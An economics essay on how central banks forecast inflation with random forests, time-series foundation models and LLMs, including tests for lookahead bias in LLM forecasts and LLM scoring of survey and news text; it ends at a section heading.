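Suppose that for twenty years a central bank has raised interest rates quickly whenever rising costs began to push up prices. Firms have learned that such episodes are brief, so they mostly absorb higher costs and wait. In the data, cost increases therefore hardly affect inflation. An adviser could read these data correctly and still be wrong to conclude that the bank can safely ignore the next cost increase, because the data come from a period when the bank acted quickly. If the bank stops doing so, firms will sooner or later notice and start to pass on their costs.

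Machine learning doesn't solve this problem, because a more flexible method just fits the same historical data more closely. For example, Lenza and colleagues report that the three-month interest rate at which euro area banks lend to each other is among the most important indicators in the ECB's forest model, and that a higher rate goes with a higher inflation forecast. That makes sense as a forecast, since the ECB tends to raise rates when it expects inflation. But if the committee used the same model to predict the effect of a rate increase, the model would forecast higher inflation.

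The usual reply is that the critique concerns choices between policies, and a central bank can use a forest only to forecast. This is largely right for the ECB, which uses the forest to assess risks up to a year ahead, too soon for a rate change to have much effect. But the forecasts can still go wrong if the central bank changes how it behaves. At the Fed, Warsh has mostly stopped giving hints about future rates. A model trained on the years of forward guidance would have learned to treat the prices of interest rate futures as a sign of the Fed's plans, but those prices now reflect more guesswork by investors.

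Successful policy can also distort the data used to train the forest. If the forest predicts high inflation, the committee raises rates and inflation stays low, the data will show worrying indicators followed by mild inflation. A forest retrained on these data would predict lower inflation the next time those indicators appeared. The effect is probably small so far, because the forest predicts at most twelve months ahead and is only one of many inputs to the committee's decisions.

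### The pandemic and the inflation surge

The US unemployment rate rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April. The previous high since monthly records began in 1948 was 10.8%. A random forest forecasts by averaging past values, so even one trained on all those records could not have forecast April's rate. Models that can forecast beyond the range of their training data also missed it, because nothing in the February data pointed to lockdowns.

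Forecasters usually fit linear models by minimizing squared errors, so one miss of 10 points counts as much as a hundred misses of 1 point. A few pandemic months in the spring of 2020 could therefore change these models' forecasts for years afterwards, unless staff removed those months or modeled them as unusually noisy. In a random forest, extreme months mainly affect forecasts for months that fall in the same leaves.

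Euro area inflation moved much less than output or employment. It fell from 1.4% in January 2020 to −0.3% in December, well within the range of earlier years, so the forest's inability to predict values outside the range of its training data didn't matter. Lenza and colleagues found that the forest kept its advantage over the linear models during this period.

Nearly all forecasters underestimated the inflation surge of 2022. In December 2021, ECB staff projected that euro area inflation would average 3.2% in 2022, but the actual figure was 8.4%. In November 2021, the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring, but it peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. Machine learning models based on random forests at the ECB and the Czech central bank also had trouble forecasting the surge.

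A random forest cannot forecast inflation above the highest rate in its training data, but this ceiling explains only part of the failure. A forest trained on data up to December 2021 could have forecast at most about 5% for December 2022, when inflation was 9.2%, so it would have missed by at least 4 points. The ECB's staff, who had no such ceiling, missed by 5.2 points for the year as a whole, slightly more than a forest forecasting the highest rate it could. The main difficulty was the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which sent energy prices far higher than forecasters had assumed.

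Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at the Bank's request and published the results in April 2024. He found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and British forecasters had seen a similar decline. He thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable given the shocks of those years. He also criticised problems the Bank could control, including outdated software, poorly maintained models and a habit of repeatedly using judgement to correct a weak model. One of his recommendations was that the Bank publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast.

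Institutions with different models made similar errors, which suggests that the shocks contributed more to them than the choice of method did. A central bank using a random forest in 2021 would probably have missed the inflation surge too. The review's criticism of model maintenance matters more for machine learning, because staff have to retrain and check these models often, and a model left unchecked after a break may keep producing plausible but inaccurate forecasts.

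### Do flexible models adapt faster?

There is a good argument that flexible models should handle these episodes better than linear ones. If firms always raise prices faster and by more after a large shock, the relationship between costs and prices is a fixed curve. A linear model fitted to calm years appears to break down when the economy reaches the steep part, but a model that had learned the whole curve would not. Lenza and colleagues find a similar bend in their data. The forest's forecast of core inflation climbs much more steeply once the share of consumers who expect higher prices passes a certain level.

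Arce and colleagues add that models which capture such patterns may reduce the need for expert judgement, especially where staff use it to make up for the limits of traditional models.

A random forest can learn the steep part of a curve only from months when the economy was on it, and the euro area had hardly any such months before 2021. The test results are consistent with this.

The forest did well when inflation drifted to a new level and stayed there for years, as before the pandemic, and poorly when inflation jumped or turned quickly, as in the financial crisis and after the invasion of Ukraine. Lenza and colleagues say it reacted slowly in France because a forest combines many trees and so takes longer to adapt to a change of regime. After such a change, most of its trees rely mainly on data from old months until enough new months accumulate to outweigh them.

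The neural network that ECB researchers tested on American data may be an exception, and its forecasts have no ceiling like the random forest's, but one test on past data isn't enough to settle the question.

Evidence from one decade supports the claim that flexible models adapt faster to slow changes, but the results for sudden changes mostly contradict it. The case for relying less on judgement seems weakest just after a break. For example, INSEE's forecasters could act on news of the war before it appeared in the monthly indicators.

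### The energy shock of 2026

The war with Iran has tested forecasters again. According to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), inflation in most economies was at or approaching its target until the conflict disrupted supplies of energy and other raw materials in late February. The ECB's *Economic Bulletin, Issue 4 / 2026* (2026) puts euro area inflation at 3.2% in May, with energy prices 10.9% higher than a year earlier. Staff raised their inflation projections to 3.0% for 2026 and 2.3% for 2027, and on 11 June the ECB raised its rates by a quarter of a percentage point.

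The forest's ceiling doesn't matter this time, because 3.2% is far below the rates of 2022. The surge could now make its forecasts too high instead, because almost all the high-inflation months in its training data come from that one episode. When energy prices and firms' selling price expectations rise together, many trees will put the current month in the same leaf as months from 2021 and 2022, after which inflation rose much higher.

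The ECB judged in June that the new shock was narrower than the one in 2022. Shortages affected oil, refined fuels and some chemicals, but container shipping outside the Strait of Hormuz was largely normal. Wage growth was also easing, which would lower the forecasts from trees that split on wages. The effect on the forest's overall forecast depends on how many trees do so. A committee that saw a high forecast from the forest this spring would have needed to know how much of it came from the 2022 data.

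Staff at the ECB and the euro area's national central banks faced a different problem, because inflation depended on when ships could pass through the strait. Oil prices fell by 15% between 19 March and 10 June as hopes of peace grew, but they remained 32% above their pre-war level. Staff therefore published scenarios for different paths of the war. No model trained on monthly data could have shown which path was likely. The ECB justified its interest rate increase by saying that it made sense across a range of the scenarios.

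This is the first large energy shock since the forest entered regular use at the end of 2022, which makes it the best test of the forest to date. The record that Arce and colleagues published in April ends with the last quarter of 2025. The ECB could settle much of the argument by publishing the ranges the forest produced in spring 2026 alongside the staff projections and the outcomes.

### The AI boom as a possible break

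AI may also change the economy that the forecasting models describe. In the BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy* (28 July 2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues warn that AI is affecting demand and supply at the same time. Investment in data centres, chips and related equipment has reached about 1% of GDP in the most exposed economies, which raises demand now. Productivity gains would increase supply, but their size and timing are uncertain. Strong growth could therefore mean either that the economy is overheating or that it can produce more than before, and the two call for opposite decisions on rates.

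The bulletin also warns that the boom may shift two benchmarks that central banks can't observe. The natural rate of unemployment is the rate at which the labour market neither raises nor lowers inflation. The natural rate of interest is the real interest rate that balances saving and investment. If forecasters misjudge either rate, they can misread the data.

In countries that the International Monetary Fund rated as better prepared for AI, unemployment rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, while it was flat in the others. The two groups differ in other ways, so AI may not be the cause. But if it is, and the newly unemployed lack the skills for the vacancies on offer, they would do little to hold down wages. A model estimated on earlier years, when each extra point of unemployment lowered inflation by 0.3 points, would then forecast inflation about 0.2 points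 too low.

Faster productivity growth would cause an error in the other direction. If wages rise 4% and output per worker rises 1%, the labour cost of each unit of output rises about 3%. Aldasoro and colleagues report a median estimate that AI will add about half a point a year to productivity growth. With the same wage growth, unit labour costs would then rise about 2.5%, and a model that relied on the past relationship between wages and inflation would forecast inflation too high.

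A half-point rise in average productivity growth is hard to detect because quarterly growth is very noisy, with a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points at an annual rate in recent American data. A statistician would need about 100 quarters of data, or 25 years, to be reasonably sure the rise had happened. Retraining a model every month won't help much with a change that takes that long to detect.

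In a July speech, *AI and monetary policy*, Lane (2026) explains why the order of events is uncertain too. If households expect AI to make them richer, they may spend more straight away, and inflation would rise before productivity does. Lane thinks it more plausible that they will learn about their new incomes gradually, which would greatly weaken the early rise in inflation. In the long run, if AI spreads like earlier technologies, it will raise the level of productivity once, and the natural rate of interest will eventually fall back. If AI speeds up innovation itself, the natural rate could stay higher permanently. The data over the next few years might look much the same in both cases.

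Lane also argues that AI could amplify ordinary shocks. Expensive energy could slow the building and use of AI, and tighter credit could hurt the AI industry, which needs a lot of capital. In a recession, firms might cut more jobs than they used to because AI can substitute for workers. A model trained on earlier recessions would then underestimate the rise in unemployment even if it correctly forecast the fall in output.

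The strongest reason to doubt that this is a break is that a similar boom has happened before. Cingari, in *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates*, reports that Warsh has compared the current boom to the late 1990s, when the Fed under Alan Greenspan kept rates lower than standard rules suggested and productivity rose while prices stayed stable. The ECB's training data include those years, but one earlier boom, centred on the United States, is weak evidence. The effects economists can measure so far are also modest. Goldman Sachs estimates, according to Cingari, that higher electricity costs will add 0.2 percentage points to American inflation in 2026 and 0.15 in 2027, far less than the forecast errors of 2022.

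Fed staff have begun to prepare for several outcomes instead of relying on one forecast. Chairman Warsh described three at a conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He used the term "SI", for "super intelligence". The Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026) explains that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use that name for AI, so it covers ordinary AI systems and doesn't imply that they surpass people.

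In the best of the three scenarios in Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026), productivity rises, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and the economy stays close to full employment. In the second, growth is also above its long-run average, but automation pushes unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, investments in AI fail to earn the expected returns, share prices fall and the economy slows.

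Past data cover these scenarios very unevenly. The first has a precedent in the late 1990s. The third resembles the fall in technology shares after 2000 and the recession of 2001, so a model trained on that period has some relevant data. The second has hardly any precedent, because above-average growth has normally brought unemployment down. A random forest would have to group such a month with others that resembled it in only some respects.

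The speech did not mention inflation, although many of Warsh's colleagues blame the building of data centres for faster price rises, the Associated Press reports. Warsh and these colleagues disagree partly about which effect of AI comes first, and the models can't determine this from the data they have. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, quotes Warsh as saying that the scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and that staff could draw many others, "probably including one that will prove most accurate".

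## Language models as forecasters and the problem of remembered history

The forecasting models described so far learn from tables of economic data. An economist can also ask an LLM for a forecast without training anything. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), economists at the Bank of Russia, give an example in *Fake Date Tests*. Their prompt sets the date at May 15, 2005, and gives a Fed policy rate of 3.0%, economic growth of 3.6% over the previous year and inflation of 3.5%. It asks for an explanation followed by a number for the policy rate a year later. Kimi-K2, a Chinese LLM released in 2025, answered 5.0%. Its explanation was that growth and inflation were both fairly high, so the Fed would probably raise the rate by a quarter of a point at each of its next eight meetings.

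The Fed did exactly that, and the rate stood at 5% on May 15, 2006. But Kimi-K2's training data includes a lot of text written after 2006, so the model may have reproduced history instead of forecasting it. The researchers had instructed it to ignore everything after May 2002, but nobody can tell from its reply whether it did.

### Getting a number from an LLM

An LLM picks each word of its reply partly at random, so the same prompt can produce 5.0% on one run and 4.25% on the next. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but even the lowest temperature doesn't remove it. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve Board study of Claude Sonnet 3.5, compared pairs of replies to identical prompts. At a temperature of zero, 42% of the pairs began with the same 50 characters, compared with 22% at the default temperature. Researchers therefore send each prompt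 many times. Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts for each date, which gives a rough distribution.

The spread of an LLM's replies shows only how much they vary from run to run, whereas the density forecast from the ECB's forest is built from past outcomes. The replies could all be close to 2% when economists are deeply uncertain, so a central bank would have to check their calibration before using their spread to estimate probabilities.

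LLMs are attractive mainly because they can use information that isn't in any monthly series, such as a report of a ceasefire. In 2024, St. Louis Fed economists Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici published inflation forecasts from Google's PaLM model that had smaller errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons, as Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) note in *MACROCAST*. However, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) point out in *Reading or Remembering?* that the forecasts for 2019 to 2023 fall within the period PaLM's training covered.

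### Models trained on numbers

A time-series foundation model applies similar methods to numbers instead of words. Its developers train it once on a very large collection of series, and it can then forecast new ones without retraining. One example is BISTRO, the BIS's adaptation of the transformer, which Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues describe in *Introducing BISTRO* (2026). They started from MOIRAI, a model trained on 27 billion observations. About 60% of these concern energy and only 0.1% economics and finance, according to the team's slides, *A foundational model for macroeconomic times series forecasting and nowcasting* (2026). MOIRAI did poorly on economic data, so the team trained it further on 4,925 series from 63 economies.

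BISTRO puts every series on a daily calendar, carrying the last published value forward until the next release, and then cuts each series into 32-day blocks. In training, the researchers hid the latest blocks of some series and adjusted the model to predict them. For each forecast, the model recalculates how much weight to give each earlier block, so oil prices can count for more in one period than in another.

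The daily calendar suits nowcasting because, on any date, the model has only the figures released by then. But the February 2025 workshop slides list nowcasting as a next step, and the 2026 paper mainly tests forecasts. The closest of these to a nowcast is the forecast of GDP growth one quarter ahead. Its error was typically about 20% smaller than that of an AR(1) model, which forecasts each value from the previous one.

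Twelve months ahead, BISTRO's error in forecasting inflation was about half the AR(1) model's in the United States, but 18% larger for the euro area as a whole and 3% larger on average across all countries. One month ahead, it was 17% larger on average. The AR(1) model was also a fairly weak benchmark, because the researchers estimated it once for each test period and didn't update it.

These tests have a problem similar to Kimi-K2's. The researchers tested BISTRO on 1995, 2005, 2015 and the years from 2023, and describe training it on all the other years from 1984 to 2024. A model tested on 2005 would therefore already have been trained on data from the financial crisis and the pandemic.

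Starting from June 2021, BISTRO forecast that American inflation would persist, while MOIRAI and the AR(1) model forecast a quick decline. But BISTRO's training data included 2021 and 2022. Koyuncu and colleagues reply that the training series carried no labels and that a model that had memorized the surge would have reproduced it exactly. This makes exact copying unlikely, but a model that has not memorized the figures can still learn from them that such surges last, which no forecaster could have done in June 2021.

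### How the past leaks into a test

Lookahead bias is error in a test of forecasting skill that arises when the model's training data include what happened later. ECB researchers avoided it in their twenty-year test by retraining the forest as the test moved forward in time, but retraining a leading LLM for every test date would cost far too much. An economist who asks a model trained on text up to 2025 to "forecast" inflation in 2022 is therefore using a model whose training text included the answer many times.

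Eliseev and Seleznev also describe context bias. Even if an LLM could ignore everything after the forecast date, it would still draw on thousands of articles about the preceding months, including what governments had announced and what companies feared. In live use, a year after its training text ends, the same model lacks this background. For example, an LLM trained on text up to mid-2025 has no information about the 2026 war with Iran unless the user describes it or the model searches the web. A test on past dates would therefore overstate how well the model forecasts in live use, even without lookahead bias.

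Revised data can also make an LLM look more accurate than it is, as they may have done for the ECB's forest model. Carriero and colleagues cite earlier research finding that revisions to annualized US GDP growth average more than one percentage point.

Crane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, without internet access, for past American statistics. Its answers for inflation and unemployment were fairly accurate back to the Second World War. Its answers for growth in GDP and industrial production reflected the booms and recessions but missed many of the quarterly swings. Its GDP figures blended the first published estimates with later revisions, regardless of which the researchers requested.

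The researchers also asked the model when the agencies had published each figure. It often gave the right date but was sometimes a few days out, and prompts that produced fewer late dates produced more early ones. On a typical day, there was a good chance that the model would treat at least one major figure as already published when it wasn't. An LLM therefore can't reliably forecast as if it were, say, March 2008, even if it tries to follow instructions to do so.

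### A fake date test, step by step

Eliseev and Seleznev's test checks whether an LLM obeys an instruction to ignore later information. They send two prompts that differ only in their dates. For the 2005 example, the prompts contain the following:

| | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date | May 15, 2005 | February 15, 2030 |
| Policy rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Growth over the past year | 3.6% (first quarter of 2005) | 3.6% (fourth quarter of 2029) |
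| Inflation | 3.5% (April 2005) | 3.5% (January 2030) |
| Ignore all knowledge after | May 15, 2002 | May 15, 2002 |
| Forecast the policy rate on | May 15, 2006 | February 15, 2031 |

In both cases, a model that follows the instruction uses the same three figures and whatever it learned about the economy up to May 2002, so the two sets of forecasts should be similar. If they differ, the model most likely used what it had learned about 2005 and 2006.

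To compare the sets, the researchers use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In an invented example, 15 of the 100 forecasts with the real date are below 4.5%, compared with 55 of the 100 with the fake date. If the gap is widest at that point, the statistic is 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. The researchers then shuffle all 200 forecasts into two random groups 10,000 times and count how often a gap that large appears. With 100 forecasts on each side, chance gives a gap of about 0.19 or more one time in twenty. Because the researchers test 80 dates, a few such gaps would appear by luck, so they apply a stricter threshold of about 0.28.

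The test covered three open-weight models from 2025, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models forecast the policy rate, inflation and GDP growth at quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. All three failed on all three variables. The differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic, when a central bank would most want to know whether a model forecasts well.

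The figures for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and a policy rate of 1%. All the models forecast lower values for every variable with the real date than with the fake one, because they mostly read the figures as the start of a recession. Kimi-K2 often mentioned events after its cutoff of November 2005, such as stress in the financial system. DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't always do so, and its explanations sounded like ordinary economic reasoning, so reading them alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. But given the same figures dated 2030, it judged rising inflation to be the larger risk.

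In another version of the test, the models could use all information up to the forecast date, as in most published studies. They failed this version too, though it doesn't separate lookahead bias from context bias. When forecasting inflation from August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

A model could fail the test for a harmless reason, such as treating 2030 as an unusual year. The researchers checked this by setting the cutoff at August 2025, after which the models had nothing to recall, and comparing forecasts for dates up to 2035. The differences were mostly much smaller. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, but it still failed when the real and fake months matched. Passing the test wouldn't prove that a model doesn't use later information, because it could use that information equally in both prompts.

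### Measuring recall directly

Another way to detect lookahead bias is to give the model a date and nothing else. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a paper first drafted in December 2025, do this with company shares. They ask whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given day, and the model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before it picks a word, the model assigns a probability to each. Their measure, lookahead propensity (LAP), adds two of these probabilities:

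$$\text{LAP}=P_{\text{up}}+P_{\text{down}}$$

A LAP near 1 means the model commits to an answer, and a LAP near 0 means it answers "unknown". On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, its ticker and the date July 29, 2020, the model Llama-3.3-70B assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The average LAP fell to almost zero for dates after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

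Gao and colleagues then check whether recall affects the forecasts. They fit this equation:

$$Y=a+b\,\hat\mu+c\,\text{LAP}+d\,(\hat\mu\times\text{LAP})+e$$

If a model's forecasts from news headlines work better where the model recalls more, that is a sign of contamination. Raising LAP, the measure of recall, by one standard deviation made the forecasts' link to the next day's share returns about 32% stronger. The effect disappeared for 2024, after the training data ended. A central bank could adapt the method to inflation, but it would have a few hundred monthly observations instead of daily data on many companies.

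Arunkumar and colleagues show that such probes need a careful baseline. They asked models whether US GDP growth in each of 100 quarters was above or below 2%, giving only the quarter. They scored the answers by how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, where random guessing gives 0.5. A model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, because its tendency to associate some dates with strong growth happened to match the data. Models whose training text predated most of the outcomes scored as high as 0.64.

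The seven modern models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them clearly beat memory-free models on the same questions. They could tell which years had strong growth, but the data were too limited to show whether they could recall individual quarters.

The study also tested whether this recall improves forecasts. The researchers added each model's reading of Fed statements and minutes to a GDP nowcast, then compared the errors with those from memory-free models across 150 monthly nowcasts covering 50 quarters. Using models with later training text changed the error by between −3.4% and +0.9%, but the smallest differences the test could reliably detect were 8.8% to 13.1%. The results therefore don't show whether recall affects a nowcast that uses an LLM only to read text.

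### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to try to keep a model from recalling past outcomes is to remove the dates from its prompts. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, gave an LLM single economic releases from 1996 to 2024 without their dates and asked for the year. It was right 5.6% of the time on average, not much better than the 3.4% expected from guessing at random among the 29 years. But a single trade balance is hard to date. An inflation prompt usually contains several figures, and even one unusual figure can reveal the date. US inflation, for example, has reached 9.1% only once in the past forty years, in June 2022.

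Masking also removes information that a forecaster would have had. In November 2008 everyone at the Fed knew that Lehman Brothers had failed, but a model given the same figures dated 2030 had no basis for forecasting a recession.

Some researchers have tried to detect and discard contaminated forecasts, using scores meant to show whether a text was in a model's training data. In March 2026, Roy, Misra and colleagues reported in *MemGuard-Alpha* that such a filter improved a share-trading strategy by 49%. They later found errors in the calculation and withdrew the result. In their corrected study, they concluded that the scores mostly reflect which model produced them, and that after adjusting for this, the scores performed about as well as random guessing.

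Training models only on text from before a cutoff date prevents them from remembering what happened later. The ChronoGPT family has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so a test on 2008 can use the version whose training data ends in 2007. Each version has only about 1.55 billion parameters, because training 26 large models would be extremely expensive. If one forecasts badly, the cause could be its small size as much as its lack of hindsight. Its training data can also be up to a year out of date.

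The same remedy takes much less computing for models trained on numbers. Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST, a model with one million parameters, and first trained it for about a day on a single graphics processor, using ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, jumps and spikes. For each monthly vintage of 126 American series, they then estimated standard economic models on that vintage alone and adapted MACROCAST using mostly data simulated from those models. Each adaptation took nine minutes.

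MACROCAST beat the AR(1) model in about 80% of combinations of series and horizon. It also matched or beat Chronos-2, a foundation model 120 times its size. Removing the leaks therefore did little to reduce accuracy, at least for monthly American data. Some hindsight remains, because the researchers chose the kinds of artificial series in 2026, knowing which shocks had occurred. MACROCAST also can't use news reports as input.

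The cleanest way to avoid this problem with a leading LLM is to test it only on outcomes published after its release. Eliseev and Seleznev recommend using the release date because a developer's stated training cutoff is often unreliable. A central bank can build its own record by saving, before each figure comes out, the prompt, the exact model version, every reply and any web pages the model retrieved. Storage costs almost nothing, but the bank has to wait for the outcomes.

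### Too few releases to judge a model

Official agencies publish consumer price inflation once a month. If a developer replaces a model every six months, the central bank has about six releases on which to judge it. Suppose a new model's root mean squared error is *r* times the existing forecast's, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of *ρ*. If errors are normally distributed and independent from month to month, the number of releases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

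$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,(1-\rho^2)}{(\ln r)^2}$$

The table takes *ρ* as 0.8, since both forecasts will miss many of the same surprises.

| Reduction in error | Monthly releases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | half a year |
| 30% | 22 | nearly 2 years |
| 20% | 57 | nearly 5 years |
| 10% | 254 | 21 years |

With six releases, a central bank could detect an improvement only if the model halved the error, and the formula overstates what can be detected in samples that small. Year-ahead forecasts are even harder to evaluate, because the model will have been replaced twice by the time the first outcome arrives.

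Testing on many countries and indicators adds less data than it seems to, because an oil shock makes most forecasts wrong at once. A central bank could also judge its procedure instead of the model, by fixing the prompt and the scoring rule, using whichever model is current, and keeping one continuous record. Economists already judge the Survey of Professional Forecasters this way, even though its members change. The record would show whether the procedure had worked over several years, but it would be little help in judging a model adopted last month.

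### Live results for recent models

Two studies published in 2026 tested LLMs on figures that had not yet been released. One of them, *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, San Francisco Fed working paper, February 2026), collected ChatGPT's forecasts of American inflation in real time. These were "largely inaccurate and stale", although prompts asking ChatGPT to forecast from a past date had produced forecasts about as accurate as standard benchmarks. One would expect this pattern from lookahead and context bias.

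The other result is more favorable. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models for six months. The models searched the web and updated their nowcasts of 16 American indicators every hour until each official release. Zhao and colleagues compared these nowcasts with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists, and with nowcasts from five regional Fed banks.

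The main score runs from −1 to +1, where 0 means equal to the consensus, and gives more weight to indicators that move share prices more. GPT-5 tied with the consensus overall, though the models' results varied widely between indicators. In simulated betting on the releases, several models were competitive with the Fed's nowcasts for GDP and unemployment.

A model could also tie with the consensus by copying it from a news site. The researchers ran three tests for copying and found no evidence of it. Even so, a model that uses economic news absorbs much of what professional forecasters think, so its agreement with them adds less information than an independent estimate would. The six-month period also included only about six releases for each monthly indicator and two for GDP.

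The two studies may be compatible, because estimating a figure due within weeks is easier than forecasting inflation months ahead, and web search supplies much of the recent context that an LLM otherwise lacks. The evidence so far supports trying LLMs as an extra nowcast, but not using them to forecast at the horizons that matter for setting rates.

Better models should help with some of this. They may reason more carefully about an unfamiliar shock, find better sources and follow instructions more closely. A central bank can check how well they follow instructions by rerunning the fake date test, which takes 48,000 replies for 80 dates and three variables. But larger models also tend to memorize more, and each new one is trained on more recent text, which leaves fewer past outcomes for a clean test. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about a year old when Zhao and colleagues published their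 results. Economists can't score even a better model's December 2026 forecast of inflation in December 2027 until January 2028.

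## Turning surveys and other text into numbers

Central banks also use LLMs to label or score texts, a smaller task than forecasting, so that staff can combine the results into an index.

A furniture maker might write in a survey's comment box that freight costs have forced it to raise prices again. Staff send the comment to an LLM and ask whether the firm reports raising prices, and the model returns "yes". They repeat this for several thousand firms, calculate the share of yes answers, and perhaps weight it by firm size and seasonally adjust it. The committee's briefing then contains one line, such as "18% of firms report raising prices, up from 15% last month".

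### Company interviews and purchasing managers' reports

ECB staff already do this kind of scoring by hand. They regularly call large companies to ask how their activity has developed, and score the answers afterwards. Two ECB economists, de Bondt and Sun, used ChatGPT for similar scoring in *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper.

The texts came from the Purchasing Managers' Index (PMI), S&P Global's monthly survey of about 5,000 euro area firms. Managers say whether output rose, fell or stayed the same, and the index is the percentage reporting a rise plus half the percentage reporting no change. Managers can also explain their answers in a comment box. S&P Global publishes some of these comments, with its own commentary, in a release of about two pages. ChatGPT read each early release since January 2008 and scored activity from −4 (significantly contracting) to +4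 (significantly expanding).

The economists averaged the monthly scores over each quarter and estimated how much of the result to add to an existing GDP nowcast:

$$\text{GDP growth}=\text{nowcast}+\beta\times\text{score}+\text{error}$$

For the staff projections, *β* was 0.08 over the whole sample, from the first quarter of 2008 to the second quarter of 2024, so a score of +2 would raise a nowcast from 0.3% to 0.46%.

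They compared the result with two benchmarks that are hard to beat: the nowcasts in the official staff projections and Eurostat's first estimate of GDP. In out-of-sample tests for 2016 to 2022, adding the score reduced the error by 8–9% relative to the staff nowcasts and by 17–18% relative to Eurostat's estimate. When the tests also covered 2023 and 2024, the version estimated on all past data was significantly less accurate than both benchmarks.

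Part of that reversal may disappear if the economists repeat the test with revised data. Eurostat's first estimates had almost no error in those two years, partly because Eurostat had not finished revising the figures. For the second quarter of 2024, the "final" figure was the first estimate itself, so any adjustment counted as a mistake. Eurostat has since had about two more years to revise its data.

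A bigger problem is that staff finish their nowcast when only two of the quarter's three releases are out. When de Bondt and Sun estimated *β* from those two, it fell to 0.05 and was no longer significant over the whole sample. The score therefore helped most when it contained information that the staff didn't have yet.

The text given to ChatGPT also included S&P Global's own assessment of the economy, so some of the score's value may come from that company's economists rather than the managers' comments. Lookahead bias is also possible because the model's training data covered most of the period.

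The wording of the prompt also affected the index. Scores from the first prompt had a correlation of 0.85 with the PMI. When the prompt instead used the question from the ECB's company interviews, which defines activity more broadly, the correlation fell to 0.69, although the model and documents were the same.

### Social media and news

Social media posts are available daily, while most surveys of households' inflation expectations are monthly or quarterly. The BIS describes a 2021 indicator that uses a random forest to pick out posts about prices and classify each as a sign of higher inflation, lower inflation or neither. The daily balance between the groups is the measure of expectations. The BIS gives no sample size, benchmark or accuracy figure for it. People who post about prices are not a random sample of the population, so a central bank would need to compare such an indicator with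 a household survey over several years, including a period when inflation changed direction.

News articles can also help explain why prices are moving. In *Parsing the pulse* (2025), BIS researchers used LLMs to build indices of sentiment about growth and inflation from American news, and split them into demand and supply components. The split could help a committee because a rate increase works mainly by reducing demand and does little about a shortage of oil. But making this split is harder for the model, which has to judge why prices are moving as well as in which direction.

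### The BIS's language models for central banks

A general model may misread the language of central banking, so Gambacorta, Kwon and colleagues retrained BERT and RoBERTa, two small open models from Google and Meta that classify text instead of writing it (*CB-LMs*, 2024). They hid words in 37,037 research papers and 18,345 speeches from central banks and trained the models to fill them in. They then ran three tests, with generative LLMs included in the last two.

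| Test | Sample | Small models before retraining | Small models after retraining | Generative LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the missing word of a central banking phrase | 100 phrases | 53% (BERT), 60% (RoBERTa) | about 90% | not tested |
| Label a sentence from a Fed statement as hawkish, dovish or neutral | 1,243 sentences, 1997–2010 | 81% (RoBERTa) | 84% (best version) | 71% (GPT-4 Turbo), 88% (GPT-3.5 Turbo after further training) |
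| Label a short news summary about US monetary policy in the same way | 237 summaries, 2015–2023 | not reported | 58–65% | 80% (GPT-4), 81% (Llama-3 70B) |

"Hawkish" means pointing to higher interest rates, and "dovish" to lower ones.

According to the BIS's report to the G20, retraining raised accuracy in parsing monetary terminology from roughly 50–60% to about 90%. That figure comes from the first test, in which a model had to complete phrases such as "lender ___ last resort". The retraining texts are full of these phrases, so the test shows that the models learned the vocabulary, but not that they judge meaning better. On actual Fed sentences, RoBERTa gained three points and BERT showed no clear gain.

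The generative LLMs' results in the second test are less certain, with a margin of error of about four points either way, because the researchers tested them on a single sample of about 250 sentences. In the third test, the large models did much better at labelling longer texts, without any special training, and their successors have improved a great deal since. The small models still have advantages, because a central bank can run them on its own computers and they stay the same until staff change them.

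A seemingly minor technical choice can also have a large effect. A compressed version of Llama-3 70B Instruct that stores each parameter in four bits scored 71% in the second test. When the researchers added five randomly chosen examples to the prompt, which usually helps, its accuracy fell to 38%. With the same examples, the accuracy of an eight-bit version fell only from 72% to 68%.

### How classification errors distort an index

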